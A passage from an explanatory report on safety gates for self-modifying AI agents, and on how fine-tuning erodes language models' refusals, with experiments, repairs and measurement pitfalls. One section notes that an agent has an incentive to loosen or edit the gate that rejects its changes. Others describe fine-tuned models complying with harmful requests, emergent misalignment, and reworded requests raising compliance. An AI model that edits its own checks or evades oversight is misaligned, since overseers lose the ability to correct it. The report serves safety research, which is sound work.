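| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 4.995% | 42 |

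The requirement grows slowly, but few real improvements win every comparison. If a new version is only slightly better, a late test may need far more comparisons than the operator can run. Failed tests also use up their shares, and restarting the count after a failure would break the guarantee.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues use such a budget in their Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test:

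1. The agent proposes changes and may compare them on development data.
2. It selects one candidate, then fixes the candidate, the current version, the score and the test.
3. It reserves the next share of the error budget before seeing any results.
4. It compares the two versions on newly drawn data, and adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for that share.
5. It records the result and continues from whichever version it kept.

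If every test is valid, the probability of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement stays within the budget.

Wu and colleagues compared this method with a rule that allowed a 5% error in every test. In one experiment, the agent adjusted the settings of a program that calculates the areas under 36 curves, and its score was the percentage of these areas that the program calculated accurately enough. Two other experiments used simulated updates, with scores in arbitrary units. Each row of the table covers 2,000 runs of 40 proposals.

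| Experiment | Rule | Runs with a non-improving change | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas under curves | quick screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Areas under curves | 5% per test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Areas under curves | shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Simulated, larger gains | 5% per test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 5,960 |
| Simulated, larger gains | shared budget | 0.15% | 1.25 | 7,135 |
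| Simulated, small gains | 5% per test | 3.95% | 0.12 | 6,524 |
| Simulated, small gains | shared budget | 0.15% | 0.03 | 6,737 |

Testing helped in the first experiment, but the shared budget added nothing to an ordinary 5% test. In the simulations, almost all the errors the budget prevented were harmless, because the changes involved had no effect. The budget also blocked useful changes. When gains were small, the agent adopted 0.32 useful changes per run instead of 1.30. By the tenth test, a change with a true gain of 0.10 had a 4.6% chance of passing, compared with 28.7% under the 5% rule. Wu and colleagues calculated that no test using the same 512 observations could have raised the 4.6% chance above 14.6%.

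The 5% rule also did much better than the 99.4% calculation might suggest. That calculation assumes that every update is unsafe and that each test has the full 5% chance of error. In the simulations, some updates were good, a quick screen removed most of the useless ones, and the test's actual error rate was below 5%.

Wu and colleagues also applied the method to an image classifier with 100 categories. The system compared the first candidate, trained at a lower learning rate, with the old version 25,000 times. Only the candidate was right in 3,941 comparisons, and only the old version in 954, so the system adopted the candidate. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate scored slightly higher on development data, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system rejected it.

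Two decisions are too few to show how often the method errs over a long run. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported a series of 40 proposals, but Wu and colleagues now treat that series as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that the adopted changes passed a valid test. Like the insulin test, the certificate covers only an average, so it does not rule out a rise in rare, dangerous mistakes.

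### Anytime-valid certificates for coding agents

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) extends this method to agents that write software. The language model stays fixed, but the agent may edit its harness, which includes the instructions, tools and limits around the model. For example, it might change how many steps it can take before it must start editing code.

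The agent runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks and calculates an anytime-valid lower bound on the improvement. It then subtracts an allowance for how the new harness can change the data the agent later encounters. If the result is above a small negative tolerance, the agent adopts the change. Otherwise it can report "no solution found" and keep the old harness. The kth test receives a share of the error budget proportional to 1/[k·log²(k + 1)], which shrinks more slowly than the shares in the table above.

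Each certificate records the decision, the error budget used and the measurements for audit. Sengupta does not claim that it proves safety. The statistical methods come from published work, but it is an open question whether their guarantees still hold when an agent generates its own proposals and data. The tolerance is another weakness. Wu and colleagues warn that a rule that permits small losses can let them accumulate.

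Sengupta's complete system solved 28 of 52 programming tasks with one language model and 34 with another, compared with 24 and 29 for a control version. But these were single runs, and Sengupta left out the gate for harness changes because it took too long, so the results give no evidence about how well that gate works.

### Scrivens's two conditions

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether any gate can limit total risk while an agent keeps improving. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth update if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts the update if it is safe. Scrivens requires that:

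- the sum of all δₙ is finite, so that the total risk is bounded
- the sum of all TPRₙ is infinite, so that the agent never stops accepting safe updates

Scrivens argues that a classifier cannot meet both conditions if safe and unsafe updates overlap. Here, a classifier is a gate that accepts or rejects an update according to measured features, x. Let p₊(x) and p₋(x) describe how common each value of x is among safe and unsafe updates, and let A be the set of values that the gate accepts. The argument links the two acceptance rates:

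1. The false acceptance rate is δ = ∫_A p₋, and the true acceptance rate is TPR = ∫_A p₊.
2. The second integral can be rewritten as ∫_A (p₊/p₋)·p₋.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(∫(p₊/p₋)²·p₋) × √(∫_A p₋).
4. The first factor depends only on how much the two groups overlap. If it equals C, then TPR ≤ C·√δ.

Scrivens uses a more general inequality, TPR ≤ C·δ^β, where β can be any number between 0 and 1 for which C is finite. In every version, reducing false acceptances to near zero also reduces true acceptances to near zero.

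If the features of safe and unsafe updates follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, C is about 1.65. With a permitted error of 5%/n³, TPRₙ is at most 0.37/n^1.5. These upper bounds add up to 0.96 over all n, so the gate would accept fewer than one safe update on average, even from an endless supply. Scrivens proves that the total is finite for any error limit that shrinks like 1/nᵖ with p above 1.

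Scrivens calculates the best that any classifier could do over a fixed number of updates. With a million updates and a risk budget of 1, which allows one false acceptance on average if all the updates are unsafe, each decision may have an error rate of one in a million. With the same bell curves, the best classifier then accepts about 87 in a million safe updates. Scrivens assumes that a verifier can prove half the updates safe, so it would accept about 500,000. With a risk budget of 0.05, the classifier would accept only about 8.

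### The Lipschitz-ball verifier

Scrivens's verifier applies the margin test from the two-parameter example to a whole network. It starts with a robot controller that has passed a safety check in a fixed set of simulated situations. The margin, m, is the robot's shortest distance from any obstacle during that check. A Lipschitz constant, L, limits how far the robot's path can move for each unit of change in the controller's parameters. If the parameters move by less than m/L, the path moves by less than m, so the robot cannot hit an obstacle in those situations. These parameter values form a ball around the original controller's parameters, much like the boxes in SafeAdapt.

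In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) built such a ball for a controller with 240 parameters. The margin was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the radius was 0.0073. Checking whether an update was inside the ball took 0.01 milliseconds, while the simulated safety check took 410 milliseconds.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the value of L. For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also derived values of L mathematically. The resulting guarantee does not depend on an estimate, but it still covers only the chosen situations. The derived values are also very conservative. For the largest controller, they give a radius of 0.00003, more than 700 times smaller than the radius from an estimated L.

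For GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the result depends on an estimate of L. Scrivens fine-tuned 147,456 added parameters on Wikipedia text, and estimated L by changing them in 100 random directions and multiplying the largest effect by five. Scrivens counted the model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 modified versions inside the ball passed, and 8 of the 100 outside it failed. The verifier accepted about 35% of updates.

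The estimated L had little effect on that result, because Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the size of the parameter vector. Dividing the margin of 16.3 by the estimate of 0.168 gives a much larger radius of about 97. The cap kept the ball within the range that the random changes had covered. If any of the eight failures lay within a distance of 97, the estimate was too low to support the larger ball. Perplexity is also a poor measure of safety, since a model can predict text well and still give dangerous instructions.

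Scrivens also gives a formula for a proved bound on language models. The bound allows about 3.5 fine-tuning steps for a model of GPT-2's size and about 2.3 for one with 7 billion parameters. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Scrivens used estimated constants instead and found no safety violations in 200 steps. A stricter check with 50 prompts found 20 violations that the simpler check had missed.

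### Testing the argument against classifiers

Scrivens acknowledges that the impossibility theorem does not cover every way of shrinking the permitted error. If the permitted error shrinks like 1/(n·ln²n), as Sengupta's budget does, the errors still add up to a finite total, but the best classifier may accept safe updates without end. This happens with the bell curves because the classifier's true acceptance rate falls so slowly that its sum grows without limit. Progress would still be slow, because the ceiling for a risk budget of 1 rises only from about 33 safe updates in 10,000 to about 87 in a million.

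The assumption about overlap affects the numbers much more. The next table shows the results of Scrivens's formula for a million safe updates with a risk budget of 1, varying only the distance between the centres of the two bell curves.

| Distance in standard deviations | Safe updates that the best classifier accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | about 1.6 |
| 1 | about 87 |
| 2 | about 2,900 |
| 3 | about 40,000 |
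| 4.75 | about 500,000 |

In three simulated robots, Scrivens measured distances of 0.059 to 0.091. At those distances, a classifier is barely better than accepting one update in a million at random. But the measurements come from random changes to small controllers. A classifier would match the verifier if engineers found features that separated safe from unsafe updates by nearly five standard deviations.

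The ball also conflicts with the proof's assumption that every set of feature values that can contain a safe update can also contain an unsafe one. If the features are the parameters themselves, the ball is an exception, because it contains only safe controllers. A classifier that takes the parameters as input could accept only updates inside the ball and so never accept an unsafe one. The theorem applies only to gates that use features in which safe and unsafe updates overlap everywhere. It doesn't show that verification is always better than any rule for classifying updates.

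Scrivens's experiments with 18 classifiers are also inconclusive. All of them failed the two conditions, including one that made no errors on its training data. But most applied a fixed rule throughout, and a fixed rule with any false acceptances eventually exceeds every risk budget. Scrivens's theory also keeps the distance between the groups constant, but an operator could separate the groups better by collecting more evidence about later updates.

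### Counting acceptances instead of gains

The figure of 500,000 is the number of accepted updates, regardless of how much each one improves the agent. In the test with 240 parameters, the verifier accepted all 500 updates it checked, but these were about 30 times smaller than the updates Scrivens had used to test the classifiers. An update of the original size typically moves the parameters by about 0.155, which is 21 times the ball's radius, so the verifier would have rejected practically all updates of that size, even though about 19% of them were safe.

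A fixed ball also limits how much the agent can improve. Scrivens's formula treats each update as a new step from the centre, so the verifier can accept any number of updates without the agent improving. When the agent instead followed the direction of greatest improvement, it moved 95% of the way to the edge in 200 accepted steps. Its performance rose from 0.2287 to 0.2355, a gain of about 3%.

To go further, the agent has to stop near the edge of the ball, verify its new parameters in full, and draw another ball around them. Scrivens calls this ball chaining. The agent re-verifies periodically and runs checks that take little compute in between. A simulated robot arm improved its reward by 4.31 points over a chain of ten balls, with each new radius depending on an estimated L.

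Chaining does not guarantee endless progress, because the new parameters may have a smaller margin, which makes the next ball smaller. If each radius were half the previous one, the agent could never move further than twice the first radius, no matter how many balls it used.

### When acceptances run out

Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for their own method. Suppose the kth test gets a share αₖ of the error budget, and the shares add up to at most δ. Suppose also that any set of test results is at most C times as likely for the actual candidate as for one that brings no improvement. A useless candidate passes the kth test with probability at most αₖ, so even a good one passes with probability at most C·αₖ. The expected number of acceptances over an unlimited run is therefore at most C·δ, which is finite.

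This limit applies to every error budget with a finite total, including the slow ones that Scrivens's theorem does not cover. It leaves those out because the ratio between two bell curves has no maximum, so a few updates can look overwhelmingly safe. Wu and colleagues instead assume that the evidence from each test has a maximum strength.

In practice, the limit can be too high to matter. With 512 win-or-loss results, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², a number with 155 digits. The theorem shows that acceptances must eventually stop, but not when. An operator who collects more data for each later test can also avoid the limit, because C then keeps growing.

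### Learning guarantees need bounded capacity

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a different risk, that an agent's changes to itself will make its test scores meaningless. Their theorem concerns capacity, measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way.

In one example, an agent separates points on a line into two classes using a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its score. Polynomials of degree d have d + 1 adjustable numbers and a VC dimension of d + 1, so with 20 points, degree 19 is enough to fit any labels, including random ones. A perfect score on those points is then no evidence that the agent will classify new points correctly.

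Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general learning guarantee exactly when the family of all models it could reach has a finite VC dimension. Under this guarantee, an agent with enough data from any fixed source gets close to the best model in the family. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough, because the versions together may form a family whose VC dimension is infinite.

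Under the Two-Gate rule, an agent accepts a change to itself only if the change passes two checks. The new model must belong to a family of limited capacity, chosen in advance. It must also reduce the error on a validation set by more than 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the smallest gain worth having. Because ε covers every model in the family at once, the agent can reuse the same validation set for any number of changes without a shrinking error budget. A larger family requires a larger ε, so the agent needs more data to prove the same gain.

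Under this rule, each accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ with high probability. If an agent starts with an error of 30%, the best model in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 changes. This would be a failure under Scrivens's second condition, since the acceptances end, even though the agent may have stopped because little improvement was left. No gate can accept changes forever if performance has an upper limit and every change must bring a minimum gain.

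### Later work on the two gates

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different rule with the same name. It has two gates. One requires enough improvement on tasks the agent used to fail, and the other limits how much its performance may change on tasks it used to complete. The rule counts the whole permitted change as a possible loss, so a good agent may have too little room left to prove an improvement. Suppose an agent fails 20% of tasks, the permitted change is 5 points, and measurement errors total 3 points. Once the agent's average score reaches 93%, no further change can pass.

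Measuring each candidate's actual losses removes this ceiling, but confirming smaller gains still takes more tests. In an experiment with data-analysis code, Cai and colleagues generated 288 outputs, and only two passed validation. Repeated tests on other tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of the outputs met the target, depending on how the agent generated them, though these estimates were very uncertain. At least one rejected change was a real improvement. Its estimated gain on failed tasks was 14.6 points, but there were so few validation tasks that the lower bound was 3.8, below the required 5.

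Wang and colleagues' own rule also works only if the agent cannot edit the gate, a weakness they discuss again in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026). An agent optimizing for a higher score has an incentive to loosen a rule that keeps rejecting its changes. Wang and colleagues suggest putting the gate in separate software or hardware, or requiring outside approval. They also suggest that the gate reject changes that would make the agent harder to correct later. The Statistical Gödel Machine similarly bars the agent from changing the test, the test data or the record of the error budget.

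All these methods therefore give up part of Schmidhuber's original idea, in which the machine could rewrite everything. Wang and colleagues consider letting the agent change the gate if it certifies that the new gate preserves the capacity limit, but they do not claim to have solved the problem of how to verify the checker itself. If the agent had to prove it could trust every future decision of a new gate that used the same proof system, it would face the difficulty from Löb's theorem again.

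## Language models whose safety training weakens under fine-tuning

A statistical gate accepts an update that raises a chosen score, but a language model can improve at a new task while becoming less safe. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on making a weapon. Other companies then fine-tune these models (train them further on new data) for jobs such as answering medical questions. Even when the new data is harmless, the fine-tuned model often complies with requests that the original model refused.

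In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues reported that a leading model complied with harmful requests more often after they fine-tuned it on an ordinary set of instructions. Researchers have since found the same effect in several families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Such retraining is common. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 public models derived from four small ones, and warns that organisations may reuse them without repeating the safety training.

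A developer cannot predict how much fine-tuning will weaken a model's safety training from the subject of the data alone. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four small models on up to five subjects each. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, the model refused fewer harmful requests afterwards, averaged over seven benchmarks. Maths problems lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while programming data lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 points in another.

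### A hundred harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on everyday instructions, starting from the released model and from two versions they had given extra safety training. The table shows the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfilled. Full training changes all the weights, while LoRA, a very common method that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

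| Version | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

A perfect score before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of the score afterwards. The version with 256 extra safety examples had a perfect 0% before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was worse than the released model in every column.

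The full-training results come from harsh training settings. After 5,000 examples, the released model's score on a four-choice test of general knowledge fell from 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA it still scored 65%, so the LoRA columns are a better guide to models that people would deploy. They show little damage to the released model after 100 examples and a great deal after 5,000.

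### Why refusals are fragile

One explanation is that refusals depend on a few directions in the network, and training on a new task overwrites them. A direction is a fixed combination of many weights or internal signals. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites earlier work in which removing a single direction from each model's internal signals nearly eliminated refusals in 13 open-weight models.

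This raises a puzzle, because a random update would hardly touch so few directions. If 10 directions out of a billion matter for safety, they receive on average a hundred-millionth of a random update's squared length. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training starts out clear of the sensitive directions and then curves into them. A simplified version has one task parameter, u, and one safety parameter, s, both starting at zero:

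1. Training moves u at a steady speed, so u = t after a time t.
2. The task pushes s at a speed proportional to u, which is zero at the start. If that speed is γt, then s = γt²/2.
3. The loss of safety grows with the square of the change in s. If it is λs²/2, it equals λγ²t⁴/8.

With γ = 0.01 and λ = 0.8, the loss is 0.1 at t = 10 and 1.6 at t = 20, so doubling the training multiplies the loss by 16. A check of the first training step would find no conflict with safety.

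The proof assumes that the original model is perfectly aligned and that the task pushes on the safety directions in this way. It also covers only early training. The growth cannot continue for long, and in Guo and colleagues' full-training results, 5,000 examples did about as much damage as 100.

Guo and colleagues' experiments support the theory's claim that safety can fail without an initial conflict. They selected the 100 examples whose gradients, the directions in which training on them pushes the weights, conflicted least with safety. Fine-tuning on these examples still raised the released model's harmful-compliance rate to 53%, compared with 76% for randomly chosen examples. A second selection method gave 67%.

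One study concludes that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact but disrupts the final layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal. After fine-tuning, the internal signal for refusing still rose through the late layers, but the signal for complying rose higher. Making each answer begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the harmful-compliance rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another, without retraining.

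Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the preference for refusing, but almost no computation remains after that layer, so a figure near 100% was to be expected. Refusals also became 11 times as sensitive to changes in part of the last layer. This measure uses gradients on refusal answers, which grow when a model becomes less likely to refuse, so the rise may partly result from the damage to refusal behavior.

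In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues found that updates for safety cannot be cleanly separated from updates for general ability. If so, a method that blocks changes along "safety directions" will either block useful learning or miss some of the damage to safety.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results also count against using one direction to measure safety. They fine-tuned a model in two ways and compared each version's refusal direction with the original model's. The version whose direction barely changed, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, fulfilled 47% of harmful requests, while the version with a similarity of only 0.72 fulfilled 1%.

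### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the training data, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The training data was itself harmful, but only in one narrow way. Guo and colleagues cite work by Giordani that attributes such effects to narrow training interfering with internal features that safety also relies on. Testing only the subject of the update is therefore not enough.

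### Three tasks in a row

Companies may fine-tune the same model several times. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the effect of this on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using LoRA to train each model on three tasks in sequence, with 5,000 examples per task. The tasks were completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. After each task, the researchers gave the model 240 harmful requests, and another language model judged the answers. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral fulfilled 52.1% of the requests and Llama 5.8%. The table shows the rates after each task.

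| Order of tasks | Mistral, after task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | Llama, after task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Science, summaries, code | 65.4% | 72.9% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3% | 66.2% | 74.6% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
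| Summaries, science, code | 68.3% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 65.4% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

Every order of updates left both models less safe, but by very different amounts. Science questions raised Llama's rate only to 10.4% when they came first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. The same update can therefore be fairly harmless to one version of a model and damaging to another, so testing it on one version does not establish its effect on others.

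The damage did not always increase with every stage. Training on code last lowered the rate from the previous stage in all four cases, though never back to the original level. The rate can also rise when the task stays the same. When the researchers split a smaller set of code examples into three rounds, it rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

### Replaying safety examples

Replay mixes stored safety examples into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to each task's 5,000. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious, with helpful answers. Training then minimised

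L = L_task + β·L_answers + α·L_match

L_task is the error on the new task. L_answers measures how poorly the model reproduces the stored answers. L_match measures how far the model's output scores on the stored examples have moved from the original model's. Setting α or β to 0 turns off the term it multiplies, and setting it to 1 turns that term on.

The next table gives averages over the first three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused on a deliberately difficult benchmark.

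| Training | Mistral, harmful requests fulfilled | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, harmful requests fulfilled | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the stored answers almost eliminated harmful compliance, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Matching kept both models close to their original behaviour. Matching is the better choice for an operator who wants earlier test results to stay informative, but it also preserves the models' faults. The original Mistral complied with half of the harmful requests, and matching changed that only slightly.

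All the methods led to similar scores on the three tasks, so those scores would not have revealed any of these differences. In two of the task orders, storing equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples reduced Mistral's over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points.

### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers often hope that this makes them safer. In November 2026, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, reported the opposite for several small open-weight models. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off without changing any weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes tested:

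| Model size (parameters) | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference for the largest model could be due to chance. For the others, a safety test with thinking off would understate the risk with thinking on, even though the model file is the same.

Latif and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. On one benchmark, the final checkpoints of both the chat and reasoning versions were less safe than earlier ones. The chat version's unsafe rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after training on example answers, then rose to 9.8% by the end of training. The reasoning version's rate fell from 35.4% to 13.8%, then rose to 15.3%. The two versions were also trained on different data, so reasoning may not explain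 the gap between them.

### Restricting the update or repairing the model

Besides replay, developers can restrict what fine-tuning changes or repair the model afterwards. These methods reduce the harm measured on chosen prompts, but they provide no formal guarantees, unlike the parameter boxes used for game agents.

**Projection** alters the update itself. Some methods remove the part that lies along known safety directions. SafeLoRA instead defines the safety direction as the difference in weights between the released chat model and the version before its instruction and safety training. If an update is too unlike that direction, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to their finished models. Llama's harmful-compliance rate fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but over-refusal rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. With the same setting, Mistral's harmful-compliance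 rate rose slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%, though a stricter setting helped in one task order. Springer and colleagues object more fundamentally that directions chosen at the start may not protect a model whose training path later curves into the sensitive region.

**Reparameterisation** means expressing the weights in different coordinates, then choosing which coordinates to freeze. Suppose safety depends only on the sum of two weights, 3 and 2. Freezing the first weight doesn't protect the sum, because the second can still change. If training instead uses the sum and the difference as coordinates, it can freeze the sum at 5 and change the difference freely, for example by moving the weights to 4 and 1.

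*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) introduced WSR-Tune, which does this for whole layers. It finds the main patterns in a layer's input signals while the model processes harmful requests and refusals, and rewrites the weights in terms of those patterns. It then freezes the tenth of the new coordinates that most affect refusals. After Llama 2 7B was trained on maths problems with WSR-Tune, the average success rate of four kinds of attack was 6.9%, compared with 20.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the maths fell from 41.2% to 39.0%.

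Most of that gain came from freezing important weights, which already reduced the attack rate to 9.2% in the original coordinates, with an accuracy of 40.4%. The change of coordinates seemed to help more in another experiment, with a Llama 2 7B model that the researchers had safety-tuned. Freezing 10% of that model's weights gave an attack rate of 34.0% in the original coordinates and 14.7% in the new ones.

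**Repair** starts from a model that has already become less safe. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. They then blended its weights, layer by layer, with those of a safer reference model. This took about four seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0%, with no loss of accuracy on medical questions. The strength of the repair matters, because in a separate run a different patch at full strength cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%.

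A little retraining can also restore safety. Guo and colleagues brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0% with 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. They then checked general knowledge, but that cannot show whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests.

Latif and colleagues repaired VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with 30 training prompts. At each step, their program made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored the copies' answers, and moved the model's weights towards those of the better copies while pulling them back towards the starting weights. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and accuracy on maths problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the unsafe share fell only to 13.8%. The same version of Claude scored the answers in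 training and in the main test, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that Claude scores highly.

### When the measurement is wrong

All these rates depend on which questions the researchers asked and how they judged the answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues examined both choices in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026). They fine-tuned four models with LoRA on five datasets, then asked each one 1,840 unsafe questions from four collections.

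The choice of test questions could reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe. After Llama 8B was trained on maths problems, it was safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. Seth and colleagues found a similar conflict in a medical model, which refused 79.5% of harmful requests on one benchmark and 22.1% on another.

The judges also disagreed, since one checked whether the model had fulfilled the request and another whether the answer was harmful. A model can discuss a dangerous subject without giving dangerous help, so the first count was generally higher. For the smallest model, the two counts often moved in opposite directions as training continued.

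Incoherent answers caused a different error. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 4B often answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of these answers unsafe. The measured rate of harm was 48.7% for its most accurate version and 27.0% for the original, but much of that increase probably occurred because the model could no longer write normal answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores, because high perplexity is a sign that the text may be incoherent.

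Missing answers can make a model look safer than it is. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 64% of the prompts on one benchmark, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting each missing answer as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, although the model had not refused the prompts it left unanswered.

Fine-tuning weakens safety in many settings, but the size of the loss depends on the training recipe, when testers measure it and what they use to measure it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been before fine-tuning, and only the smallest model was worse on average. Seth and colleagues trained for a single pass, so they may have measured their models near the worst point.

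### Re-testing after an update

Anyone re-testing a fine-tuned model should run the old and new versions on the same prompts, with the same judge and settings. A published score for the original model is a poor baseline if it came from a different test. Small losses can add up, so the comparison should also include the version that passed the full safety review. Suppose a company accepts any update that raises harmful compliance by less than 12 percentage points over the previous version. It would have accepted all three Llama updates in the order science, code, summaries, even though the model's harmful compliance rate rose from 5.8% to 27.9%.

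Small tests can miss small changes because their results vary by chance. With 240 independently drawn prompts and a true rate of 6%, two tests of the same unchanged model can easily differ by 4 points. Latif and colleagues tested the same models twice with the same recorded settings, and one repaired model scored 3.0 points worse than the original in the first test and 5.5 points better in the second. They therefore generated eight answers to each prompt for their main results.

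General safety tests can also miss damage in the area where a company uses the model. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, it fell from 8.3% to zero. The share of answers to those prompts that cited attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The company would need both kinds of test, along with harmless requests to detect over-refusal.

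Even a thorough comparison covers only the wordings the testers used. Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles while keeping their meaning. The most effective style raised the share that Qwen2.5 1.5B fulfilled from 13.1% to 91.5%. An update could leave the model's responses to the original requests unchanged and still make it easier to manipulate through rewording, so testers need to include reworded requests each time.

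## A coding assistant retrained every five hours

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned each of their models three times and could take their time testing it after each round. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has released new versions of its Composer model to the public as often as every five hours. Composer is an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files, searches the code and runs commands. Each new version is trained on users' reactions to the previous one.

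### How the cycle works

Cursor first used this kind of training for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported in September 2025 that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar cycle for Composer:

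1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users who have chosen "Auto", the setting in which Cursor picks the model.
2. The editor records how they respond, which yields billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of interaction.
3. Cursor's software turns these reactions into rewards, which are numbers that score what the model did.
4. Training adjusts all the model's weights to earn higher rewards.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites.
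6. If there are no significant regressions, it deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The assistant is retrained this often partly because the training method works best on data from the version it is updating. Older data makes the method more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

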